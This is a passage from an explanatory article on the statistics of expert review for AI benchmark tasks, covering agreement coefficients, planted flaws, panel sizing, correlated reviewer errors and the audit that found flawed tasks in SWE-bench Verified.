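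The students rated the tasks 4.24 on average for authenticity, or how well they represent real teaching situations, and the scoring criteria 3.93 for how well they separate good responses from poor ones. Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings of the criteria was −0.01 overall. It was negative in 8 of the 12 areas of teaching and never above 0.10. Edgell and colleagues don't report an alpha for authenticity, so the poor agreement on the criteria doesn't directly undermine the 4.24.

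They point out that most ratings were 4 or 5, which can lower alpha in the same way that a high approval rate lowers kappa. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the ratings of the criteria had a standard deviation of 0.99, a considerable spread on a five-point scale. An alpha near zero means that two students rating the same task's criteria differed about as much as two students rating different tasks' criteria. The average of 3.93 therefore hardly helps a developer decide which criteria to rewrite.

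The reviewers' backgrounds may be a better explanation. Only eight had taught before, and Edgell and colleagues suggest that the students applied their own standards of good teaching despite five hours of training. Experienced teachers might agree more, although their teaching philosophies can differ too.

The review also produced a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. This statistic measures whether people who give high scores on some items also give high scores on others, not whether reviewers agree. Edgell and colleagues read it as an early sign that the tasks measure one underlying concept. But a high value would also result if each student were consistently lenient or strict across all the tasks. They acknowledge that filling in missing ratings with averages may have raised alpha further.

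### High approval with real agreement

Liu and colleagues found much better agreement when they reviewed EVOCOWORK's adapted office tasks. The two reviewers of each task gave the same verdict on 92 of 96 tasks, and alpha was 0.86 for their more detailed judgements of the instructions and reference answers.

A high approval rate doesn't always lead to a low coefficient. Most of these tasks passed too, with a final count of 84 passed and 12 flagged or rejected. Since the reviewers disagreed on only four tasks, they must have independently objected to at least eight of the same tasks. Chance alone would have produced only one or two shared objections. If the verdicts were grouped into pass and not pass, kappa would be roughly 0.8.

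The high agreement between reviewers is good evidence that they were noticing the same things, but weaker evidence that they were right, because they all worked on the benchmark. Agreement coefficients compare reviewers with one another, so two experts who make exactly the same mistakes can have a kappa of 1.

### A p-value is not an agreement coefficient

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) presents AC/DC, a Sakana AI system that creates new models by merging existing ones, while another model writes increasingly varied tasks to test them. Three experts reviewed a sample of generated tasks mixed with tasks from established benchmarks, without knowing which were which. They judged 97.8% of the generated tasks correct and 68.9% unlike those in standard benchmarks. The paper claims "strong inter-rater agreement" on these two criteria,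 citing p-values of 0.46 and 0.57.

The p-values come from chi-square tests of whether the reviewers' approval rates differ by more than chance would explain. A large p-value means the test found no clear difference between the rates. It doesn't mean that the rates are the same or that reviewers approved the same tasks. If two reviewers judge the same 100 tasks and each rejects a different 10, their approval rates are identical and the p-value is 1, but their kappa is −0.11.

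Each task in this study apparently received only one expert's verdict, so there is no agreement between experts to measure. The paper's appendix lists 94 assessments, 45 of generated tasks and 49 of benchmark tasks, which works out to one per task.

The correctness test also had no realistic chance of finding a difference in strictness between the reviewers. The 97.8% approval rate is 44 of 45 tasks, so there was only one rejection. The reviewers' creativity rates and the other published figures imply that they judged 13, 14 and 18 of the generated tasks. Depending on which reviewer made the one rejection, the p-value could only have been about 0.28, 0.32 or 0.46, none of which is statistically significant. The reported 0.46 fits a rejection by the reviewer who judged 18 tasks.

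For creativity, the reviewers' rates ranged from 21.4% to 69.2%, and the p-value was 0.02. Dai and colleagues attribute the variation to the subjectivity of the criterion. They may be right, but each reviewer saw different tasks, so one may have received more creative ones.

"Correct" also had a limited meaning in this study. The guidelines required reviewers to check that a task was clear, free of contradictions and possible to solve, and that any question had a well-defined answer, but not to check the stored answer or the scoring code. One generated task in the paper states that all birds can fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins can't fly. The solver must then give "the most consistent conclusion". One reviewer might accept the contradiction as the point of the exercise, while another might reject the task because the guidelines prohibit contradictions. A second verdict on each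 task would have shown how often reviewers disagreed in this way.

### Planting flawed tasks

Kappa is undefined when every verdict is an approval, because *E* is then 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is the case for *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computer interfaces. Three annotators completed all 278 tasks in a sample. They could flag tasks as broken or ambiguous, but flagged none. The paper treats this as evidence against widespread defects, which is reasonable, since the annotators completed every task. But they may have resolved some ambiguities without noticing or mentioning them.

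To test whether reviewers would notice flaws, a developer can take tasks that independent experts have already checked, introduce a known fault into each, and mix them with the ordinary tasks. For the fridge task, the developer could clarify the leaflet and then either change the correct answer from 37 to 52 or delete the storage limit for one vaccine. The reviewers may know that the pool contains planted faults, but not which tasks have them.

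The share of tasks with planted flaws that experts approve directly estimates *b*, the probability that an expert approves a flawed task. Agreement coefficients can't estimate *b*, because that requires knowing which tasks are flawed. The developer should also include unaltered tasks from the same checked set to estimate *a*, the probability that an expert approves a sound task, because an expert who rejected everything would look excellent if tested only on flawed tasks.

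These two rates give the approval rate a much clearer meaning. In the two-type model, the approval rate equals *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*, where *s* is the share of sound tasks. Rearranging gives:

*s* = (approval rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose experts approve 95% of the ordinary tasks and 98% of the tasks known to be sound. If they approve 30% of the planted flawed tasks, about 96% of the ordinary tasks are sound, but if they approve 90% of the planted flawed tasks, only about 62% of the ordinary tasks are. This estimate becomes unstable when the approval rates for known-sound and planted flawed tasks are close together, but a panel with such similar rates is not much use for screening.

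Liu and colleagues tested their automatic graders in a similar way, using empty folders and corrupted files that should have scored zero. The graders gave some credit to an empty folder on 15 of the 60 spreadsheet tasks and 7 of the 60 document tasks. In a separate check, people scored agents' outputs on the same rubrics with alphas between 0.97 and 0.99, but that near-perfect agreement could not have shown that a grader would give credit to an empty folder.

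Planted flaws also make the pool more balanced, which raises kappa for the same level of raw agreement. *Hippo* (2026) used a balanced sample to check records of agents' attempts at web tasks. An AI judge had classified half of the attempts as genuine successes and half as successes by luck. Two people agreed on 97.5% of the 200 records, with a kappa of 0.95. If each had put only 5% of the records in the "luck" group, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.74. Because the mix affects kappa so much, a developer who plants flaws should report the detection rate itself and leave the planted tasks out of the approval rate.

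The developer should break down the detection rate by type of flaw, since a panel may catch every missing file but overlook most unfair graders. The developer can then set a target for each type according to how much harm it does. Edgell and colleagues plan a similar target for their automatic grader, which should catch at least 80% of the responses that practitioners fail. They care more about missed failures than false alarms, because a person can check a false alarm before it affects a learner.

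The main weakness of planted flaws is that they may be easier to spot than natural ones. A generator's mistakes often look plausible, whereas a developer who alters an answer by hand may leave an obvious inconsistency. Old versions of tasks that experts have since corrected are a good source of realistic flaws, as long as the reviewers haven't seen them before. But even these include only flaws that somebody has already noticed, so if every hospital pharmacist misreads the same leaflet, the developer probably won't know to plant that mistake.

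## How many experts, and how many tasks

A developer who can pay for 150 expert verdicts could have five experts judge the same 30 tasks, or get one verdict on each of 150 tasks. Deciding which tasks to keep requires several verdicts per task, because a single expert makes too many mistakes. For estimating what share of a generator's tasks are flawed, it is usually better to cover more tasks, since a fifth opinion on one task adds little information about the others.

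In the two-type model, with 70% of the tasks sound, a developer could estimate the pool's approval rate to within about 7 percentage points from one verdict on each of 150 tasks, but only to within about 10 from five verdicts on each of 30 tasks. However, a developer who kept every task that a single expert approved would make the wrong decision on about 19 tasks in 100, compared with 8 when keeping only tasks that at least four of five experts approved.

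### Rules from test construction

People who write exams and questionnaires have long used panels to choose their questions, and they have rules for how many approvals are enough. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the best-known rule in the 1970s. As Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, recount, civil rights laws and court cases had made it important for American employers to show that their hiring tests matched the job. Lawshe asked each panel member to rate each test item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *N* experts rate an item and *n*ₑ of them call it essential, the content validity ratio is:

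CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If an approval counts as an "essential" rating, the fridge task's 4 approvals out of 5 give a ratio of 0.6.

Lawshe published a table of minimum values that his colleague Lowell Schipper had calculated, but neither recorded the method. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, worked out the exact values. They asked how many "essential" ratings a panel must give before coin-flipping becomes an unlikely explanation, meaning that experts who tossed coins would reach that number at most 5% of the time. The answer is 5 of 5, 7 of 8, 9 of 10 or 10 of 13. Five coin-flippers would produce four or more approvals 19% of the time, so 4 of 5 is not enough. (Wilson and colleagues had published a different table, but Ayre and Scally advise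 against using it because its approximation leaves out a correction that small panels need.)

Nurse researchers more often use the content validity index, which is simply the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. In 1986 Mary Lynn proposed that a panel of five or fewer should be unanimous, while a larger panel could accept an index as low as 0.78. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, suggested that 0.78 is good evidence for any panel of three or more. They reached this figure by converting the index into a modified kappa, which corrects for chance:

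modified kappa = (index − *P*) / (1 − *P*)

Here *P* is the probability of getting exactly the observed count if each expert decided by flipping a coin. For 4 of 5 it is 5/32, or about 0.16, so the modified kappa is (0.80 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.76. The fridge task therefore passes Polit, Beck and Owen's rule but fails both Lawshe's and Lynn's.

| Panel size | Approvals needed under Lawshe's test | Approvals needed for an index of 0.78 |
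|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 13 | 10 | 11 |

Developers sometimes quote a content validity index for a whole set of items, and this number is ambiguous. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that some researchers average the index over all items, while others report the share of items that every expert approved, often without saying which they used. The three pools in the section on approval counts all have an average of 0.80, but the share of tasks with unanimous approval is 0.33 in one, 0.80 in another and 0 in the third.

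### Why beating a coin is not enough

Lawshe's test can show that more than half of all qualified experts would probably approve a task. This is much weaker than showing that the task is sound, because experts who miss a flaw approve the task rather than choosing at random.

If 70% of hospital pharmacists would overlook the ambiguity in the vaccine leaflet, a panel of five would approve the task unanimously 17% of the time. A bigger panel would be more likely to pass it. Lawshe's test requires 15 approvals from a panel of 20, which this flawed task would get 42% of the time, and 26 from a panel of 40, which it would get 81% of the time. The test works as intended in these cases, since most pharmacists do approve the task, but they are wrong to approve it.

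The modified kappa has the same weakness because it also compares experts with coin-flippers. If reviewers skimmed every task and each approved a random 95% of them, they would unanimously approve 77% of the pool, and each of those tasks would have a modified kappa of 1.

These rules suit their original purpose of deciding whether an item belongs in a test. If nearly all hospital pharmacists consider dealing with fridge failures essential to their job, that more or less settles whether a pharmacy exam should cover them. But a majority can be wrong about how many vials to discard after a failure.

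### What each extra expert adds

A more useful way to choose a panel size is to estimate how many wrong decisions each extra expert would prevent. The table gives rounded estimates for 100 tasks in the two-type model, using the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes for each panel. Discarding a sound task and keeping a flawed one count as equally bad.

| Experts per task | Best threshold | Sound tasks lost | Flawed tasks kept | Wrong decisions |
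|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Going from five experts to seven requires 200 more verdicts and prevents between three and four mistakes. Scientists took an average of 16 minutes to answer the laboratory questions in VIALS. If each verdict takes that long, the change requires about 15 hours of expert time per mistake prevented. Going from seven to nine requires about 47 hours per mistake prevented. A developer who can generate a replacement task for $50 would probably use five experts, while one testing for a dangerous ability might use nine.

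All of these figures assume that experts make their mistakes independently. When they don't, the later rows of the table are much too optimistic.

### Estimating a generator's flaw rate

To estimate a flaw rate, a developer needs a large enough random sample of tasks. For Shahidi and colleagues, engineers checked 30 of the roughly 600 tasks in the pools and rated six of them poor. These tasks came from real code changes, so the 20% doesn't estimate the flaw rate for tasks that a machine writes from scratch, but the same result would be equally uncertain for any generator.

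The 95% interval around that 20% runs from about 10% to 37% by the score method, or from 8% to 39% by the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method. The pools could therefore contain fewer than 60 poor tasks or more than 220. The sample included only six tasks from each of the five groups of developers for whom Shahidi and colleagues built benchmarks, so it is even less informative about any one group. Even if all six tasks from a group had been good, up to 46% of that group's tasks could still have been poor.

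The interval also depends on every engineer's rating being correct. If engineers make mistakes as often as the experts in the two-type model, correcting for their mistakes, as in the section on agreement coefficients, doubles the width of the interval. The best estimate happens to stay at 20%, but the true share of flawed tasks could be from 0 to about 55%.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated how the margin of error shrinks as people check more items. If 10% of a batch of 1,000 items are wrong, checking 100 gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points, and checking 200 gives 3.75. For a pool of 600 tasks with a flaw rate near 20%, a margin of 5 points would take about 175 checks, nearly six times as many as Shahidi and colleagues made.

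Klie and colleagues also warn that these calculations assume independent errors. When several labels in one sentence may be wrong for the same reason, they recommend sampling whole sentences. Errors in generated tasks can be related in the same way. If a generator writes ten tasks from each source document, misreading one document may spoil all ten, so 100 tasks from ten documents provide much less information than 100 tasks from 100 documents.

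### Dividing a budget between experts and tasks

Several studies of how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters have reached conflicting conclusions. They are about using human ratings to compare AI systems, so their results apply to task review only by analogy.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines how often repeated studies would rank translation systems in the same order. Rating documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each. But in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models and found that it can be better to rate fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings for each.

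The studies probably conflict mainly because they measure different things. An average score becomes more stable as the number of items grows, and a second rating of the same item helps only a little. Researchers need many ratings of each item to compare how opinions are spread, for instance whether a model predicts that 60% or 90% of people would find a comment offensive. Pandita and colleagues found some support for this in a dataset of social media comments. One rating per comment was most efficient for measuring whether a model matched the majority label, while most measures of how closely it matched the spread of opinion did better with 4 to 20 ratings. The pattern was less clear in their 350 chatbot conversations, where even the majority-label measure did best with 40 ratings each.

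A generator's flaw rate is an average, so the advice to cover more items applies to it. But a developer who wants to know what share of pharmacists would approve each task needs many more than five verdicts per task.

More tasks can't make up for having too few experts, because a strict reviewer lowers the approval rate of every task they judge. Pandita and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation using comments rated in batches of 20, where the same people rated every comment in a batch. Detecting a difference between two models in how often they matched the majority label took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored this grouping, and 2,500 when it kept the raters together with their batches.

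The three SkillSafetyBench reviewers, who differed so much in strictness, illustrate the problem in task review. If they are treated as a sample of all similar experts, the estimated average acceptance rate is 84%, with a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Having the same three people review another 1,000 cases would hardly reduce that margin. For estimating a flaw rate, 15 experts judging ten tasks each are better than three judging 50 each.

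### Choosing a panel size from a pilot

A small pilot can show how many ratings each item needs. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used one to plan a study in which people rated the creativity of drawings, most of them made by AI agents. They started from the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r*₁ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing, the average of *k* people's ratings has this reliability:

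reliability = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wanted a reliability of at least 0.75. Solving the formula for *k* gives 3(1 − *r*₁)/*r*₁, rounded up. In a pilot with 30 drawings, *r*₁ was 0.33 for creativity, which would require seven raters. But 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, so they used the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.21, and recruited 12 raters per drawing.

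This turned out to be wise. The full study reached a reliability of 0.80, which implies an *r*₁ of about 0.25, and at that level seven raters would have reached only 0.70. (The pilot and the full study used slightly different versions of the correlation, so the comparison is approximate.)

The Spearman–Brown formula also works for approval counts. Two experts' verdicts have a correlation of 0.28 in the two-type pool, so a count from five experts has a reliability of 0.66, and reaching 0.75 would take eight experts. These figures depend heavily on the pool. If 95% of the tasks were sound, the correlation would fall to 0.11 and reaching 0.75 would take 25 experts, even though a developer who kept every task without review would be wrong only 5% of the time. Reliability is low in such a pool because the tasks barely differ in quality, which is also why kappa is low when experts approve nearly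 everything. Spearman–Brown is therefore most useful for graded ratings of varied material, and the number of wrong decisions is a better guide for screening tasks.

### When experts make the same mistakes

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all agreement as a good sign, but experts may also agree because they share a mistake. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two experts, a panel of *n* experts is worth only this many independent ones:

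effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = 0.4, five experts count as 5/2.6, or about two independent experts. The effective size never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 2.5 in this case, so no number of experts can match three independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of people needed to match *m* independent ones, which is *m*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *mr*). At *r* = 0.4, matching two independent experts takes six people, and matching 2.4 takes 36.

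The best measurements of this effect come from panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five provided nearly all of that. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

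More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much. The Dawid–Skene model, which assumes independent errors, got 70.7% correct on this dataset, slightly less than the 72.0% from a simple majority vote.

Other model panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, reports that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which implies a ceiling of 1.4 to 2 independent judges. Those correlations appear to be between the judges' scores, not their errors. Accurate judges would also give similar scores, so the ceiling may be too low.

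Human panels are probably more independent, but the evidence is limited. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Five such people would count as three or four independent ones. But these were ordinary annotators, not experts with the same professional training. The correct answer was also defined as whatever most of the people said, so the majority could never be wrong and the estimate leaves out mistakes that most people share.

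The main danger in task review is mistakes that most people share. In the original two-type example, less than 1% of the tasks that all five experts approve are flawed. Now suppose that ten of the 30 flawed tasks look sound to everyone, perhaps because the pharmacists all add up the hours out of habit when the leaflet says not to. Experts approve these ten tasks 90% of the time, as often as sound ones, and the other 20 flawed tasks 40% of the time, as before.

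| Unanimous panel of | Sound tasks kept | Ordinary flawed tasks kept | Flawed tasks that look sound kept | Flawed share of kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 21% |
| 3 | 51.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 14% |
| 5 | 41.3 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 13% |
| 10 | 24.4 | under 0.1 | 3.5 | 12.5% |

When five experts must all approve a task, about 13% of the kept tasks are still flawed. Adding experts removes the few ordinary flawed tasks that remain, but experts reject flawed tasks that look sound at the same rate as sound ones. There are ten flawed tasks that look sound for every 70 sound ones, so the flawed share cannot fall below 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

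The effective panel size would not reveal this problem. The correlation between two experts' verdicts on flawed tasks is only 0.23 in this example, compared with 0.375 in the earlier example, where half the flaws were subtle and each expert missed those 70% of the time. Yet a larger panel helps in the earlier example, reducing the flawed share of unanimously approved tasks from 6% with five experts to under 2% with ten. More experts will eventually expose a flaw that 30% of them can see, but not one that none of them can see. The correlation measures how much experts' mistakes overlap on average, so it does not distinguish between these two kinds of flaw.

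### Reviewing in stages

A developer can collect fewer verdicts by not asking every expert about every task. With a threshold of 4 of 5, four approvals or two refusals settle the decision on a task. If experts judge one after another without seeing earlier verdicts, and the developer stops once the decision is settled, 100 tasks in the two-type pool take about 392 verdicts instead of 500, with the same decisions.

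Working in two rounds is usually more practical. Three experts first judge every task. The developer keeps the tasks that all three approve, drops those with two or more refusals, and sends the rest to two more experts, who must both approve. This takes about 351 verdicts and keeps 64.8 sound tasks and 3.3 flawed ones, compared with 64.3 and 2.6 when all five experts judge everything. But the tasks no longer have comparable approval counts, so the developer has to publish the rule along with the results.

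A developer can also check a whole pool in stages. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which inspectors accept or reject a batch without estimating its exact error rate. For example, a developer could check up to 40 random tasks and accept the pool if no more than four are flawed. A pool with 5% flawed tasks would pass 95% of the time, and one with 20% would pass 8% of the time. The developer can stop at the fifth flawed task, which would turn up after about 25 checks on average in the worse pool. Shahidi and colleagues found six poor tasks in a sample of 30, which would have failed this plan.

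Klie and colleagues calculate that checking items one at a time and stopping early can take about half as many checks as estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. The reduction is smaller if the true rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, because reaching a decision then takes more checks. The developer must also fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps checking until the error rate happens to look good will accept too many bad pools.

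Reviewing in stages does not help catch flawed tasks that look sound to everyone. The two-round rule adds experts only when a task is disputed, and nobody disputes these, so it keeps about nine of the ten. A developer should therefore use some of the saved verdicts to have a different kind of reviewer check a random sample of the unanimously approved tasks.

### Panels with different blind spots

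A reviewer with different blind spots can catch flawed tasks that any number of similar reviewers would miss. Suppose the tasks that all five pharmacists approved go to a sixth reviewer, who works for a vaccine manufacturer and knows how the company sets its storage limits. This reviewer approves 90% of sound tasks but only half of the flawed ones, including those that look sound to pharmacists. Requiring the sixth approval would reduce the flawed share from 13% to about 8%, which no number of extra hospital pharmacists could do. Even if the sixth reviewer had time for only 40 of the unanimously approved tasks, there would be a 93% chance of catching at least one flawed task and learning that the panel has a blind spot.

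Kohli's figures support the same conclusion. Halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges at the old correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.6.

Reviewers from different groups can still make the same mistakes, though. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. But Kohli found almost no such gap, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different developers. Two pharmacists from different hospitals may likewise have learned from the same textbook. The developer can check for shared mistakes directly by planting flaws and seeing which reviewers miss the same ones.

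A model could cheaply fill one of the seats on a panel. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether this is acceptable. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with, say, three human verdicts each, replaces one verdict per item with the model's, and compares the agreement coefficient before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably no more than about 10%. About 100 items are often enough. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets of labelled text, images, audio and video, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. None of the datasets was about reviewing evaluation tasks.

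However, this test rewards a model for agreeing with people. A model that makes the same mistakes as the pharmacists would pass easily, and might raise the panel's agreement. Passing shows that the model can adequately replace one more similar expert, so the developer still has to find someone who would notice what the others miss.

A varied panel also needs a different approval rule, because a lone objection may come from the only member who knows the subject. If the manufacturer's specialist objects to the interpretation of the leaflet in a task, the task should go back for repair, even if the other four members approve it.

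## What happened when approved tasks were used

Few benchmarks get a second expert review after release, so developers seldom learn how many flaws the first panel missed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is the best-documented exception. Three developers approved each task in 2024, and in 2026 a larger group of engineers re-examined the ones that a strong model kept failing. The tasks come from code repositories, so their flaw rates don't apply to machine-written tasks. But reviewers probably miss flaws in both kinds for the same reasons, because both need a description, a solution and a grader that fit together.

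### Three reviewers with a veto

Each task in the original SWE-bench starts from a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request that someone posted for one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer later fixed the issue and added tests with the fix. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent can't see. The first group failed before the original fix and should now pass, and the second passed before and should still pass.

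OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 of these tasks. Each developer first had to pass a qualification test drawn from 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then judged each task separately, scoring from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or found another major fault, so it needed 3 of 3 approvals to stay.

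This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of cases and to the description in 38.3%. OpenAI expected the rule to remove many sound tasks but accepted this so it could be more confident in the rest.

When the pool is this poor, a fair number of flawed tasks get through even if any one reviewer can veto a task. The two-type model assumes that each expert approves 90% of sound tasks and 40% of flawed ones. Under that model, three reviewers would all approve 31.7% of a pool only if about 38% of it was sound, and about one in eight of the tasks they kept would be flawed. If 70% of the pool were sound, about one in 28 of the kept tasks would be flawed.

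### Fewer hard tasks

The screening removed many impossible tasks. GPT-4o, with the best open-source software around it, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the screened one. An easier mix of tasks could have caused part of the increase, so OpenAI also compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty. Scores rose within the bands too, which is better explained by the removal of impossible tasks than by the removal of hard ones.

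The final set had an easier mix of tasks than the original. Reviewers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task, and they put 22.2% of the original tasks at more than an hour, compared with only 45 of the final 500, or 9%. The share fell even though OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and chose at random only among the shorter ones. The published figures imply that roughly 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

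Long tasks may have had more flaws. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the original fix changed an average of 5 lines of code in tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, and 50 lines in those estimated to take one to four hours. When a change is larger, there is more for the tests to check and more that the description could omit. The three reviewers also have more to object to, so some of the lost tasks were probably sound.

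The time estimates came from reading the tasks rather than doing them, and they may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small check by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Engineers completed four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, taking 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to establish much, and the engineers may not have known the code.

### What the second review found

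By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to flaws in the models or in the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every objection.

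A review found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, although the task description didn't require it. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other seven had various faults.

All 82 tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024. They make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that wrote correct code every time, without guessing or remembering the hidden details, might score only about 84%. The leading score of 80.9% was already close to that.

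The 59.4% rate comes from the 138 audited tasks and can't be extended to the other 362. OpenAI audited those 138 because a model kept failing them, and graders that reject correct solutions cause failures. Selecting tasks by failure therefore yields a disproportionate number of flawed ones, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam. Tests that reject correct solutions should be much rarer among the tasks that o3 solved nearly every time.

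That group can still include flawed tasks. If the tests are too weak, wrong solutions pass and the task looks fine. A model may also have seen the original fix in training and use details from it that a newcomer could not know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

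The 82 flawed tasks are therefore a minimum, provided the engineers judged them correctly. Reviewing a random sample of the other 362 tasks would have made it possible to estimate how many tasks in the whole benchmark are flawed, but OpenAI doesn't report such a review. It also doesn't report how many of the six engineers had to agree before a task counted as flawed.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They started with 85 tasks that none of five leading entries had solved, inspected 40 of them and found 14 flawed, or 35%. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be flawed. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

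The two estimates differ mainly in how many of the failed tasks the reviewers considered flawed. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were flawed, the total would be 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the 95% interval for 14 out of 40 is about 22% to 50%. But Brand and Denain chose tasks that every entry had failed, where flaws should be especially common, and they deliberately judged them strictly. OpenAI's engineers probably noticed faults that Brand and Denain missed.

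Brand and Denain were confident in the benchmark partly because each project's maintainers had accepted every fix. Their acceptance is weak evidence that a task is sound, because a maintainer checks that the fix works and has no reason to ask whether someone who had read only the issue could pass the same tests.

### A flaw in one import line

One of the flawed tasks, pylint-4551, concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that it ignores type hints, notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave an example with a variable `a` marked as text, and asked for the diagram to show something like "a : String".

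There are several sensible ways to do this. The original developer wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name but the description doesn't mention. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. An agent can therefore produce perfect diagrams and still fail because it gave its function another name or put the code in an existing one.

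OpenAI doesn't explain why three reviewers accepted this task, but they could easily have missed the flaw. The request is clear, and the tests match the original fix, which defines the `get_annotation` they import. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to imagine a different correct solution and follow it through the tests. A developer who wrote a solution without seeing the original would probably have hit the import error immediately. The pharmacists who read "52 vials" beside the arithmetic were in the same position as these reviewers.

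The reviewers knew to look for such flaws. The main example in OpenAI's 2024 announcement is a test in another project, scikit-learn. It passes only if the agent produces a deprecation warning in the original developers' exact words, though the task description doesn't ask for a warning.

Reviewers also seem to have made this mistake repeatedly. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) presents an AI tool for finding flawed programming tasks. To get reliable human labels for testing it, the researchers took the 2024 reviews of all 1,699 tasks, not just the 500 that OpenAI published, and kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers had agreed. Two of the researchers then reread these tasks, looking for two common mistakes. They removed 148 of roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted, mostly because the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't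 give. They removed only 34 of about 1,050 tasks whose descriptions all three had accepted, mostly because key information was available only through a link. Reviewers thus seem much better at judging descriptions than tests.

Other flaws take specialist knowledge to spot. In sympy-18199, a task from a mathematics library, the description reports that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero in certain cases. The original developer fixed this and two other issues together, and the tests cover all three. An agent can therefore fix the reported problem completely and still fail, but a reviewer would have to match each test to its issue to realise this. The 2024 reviewers had time to get to know each codebase, but they weren't necessarily experts in it.

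OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other developers stop too. Researchers still use the benchmark for smaller models. In October 2026, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* used it to compare versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, the best of which solved 66.2% of the tasks. A model at that level also fails many sound tasks, so flawed tasks account for a smaller share of its errors than they do for stronger models.

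### SWE-Bench Pro

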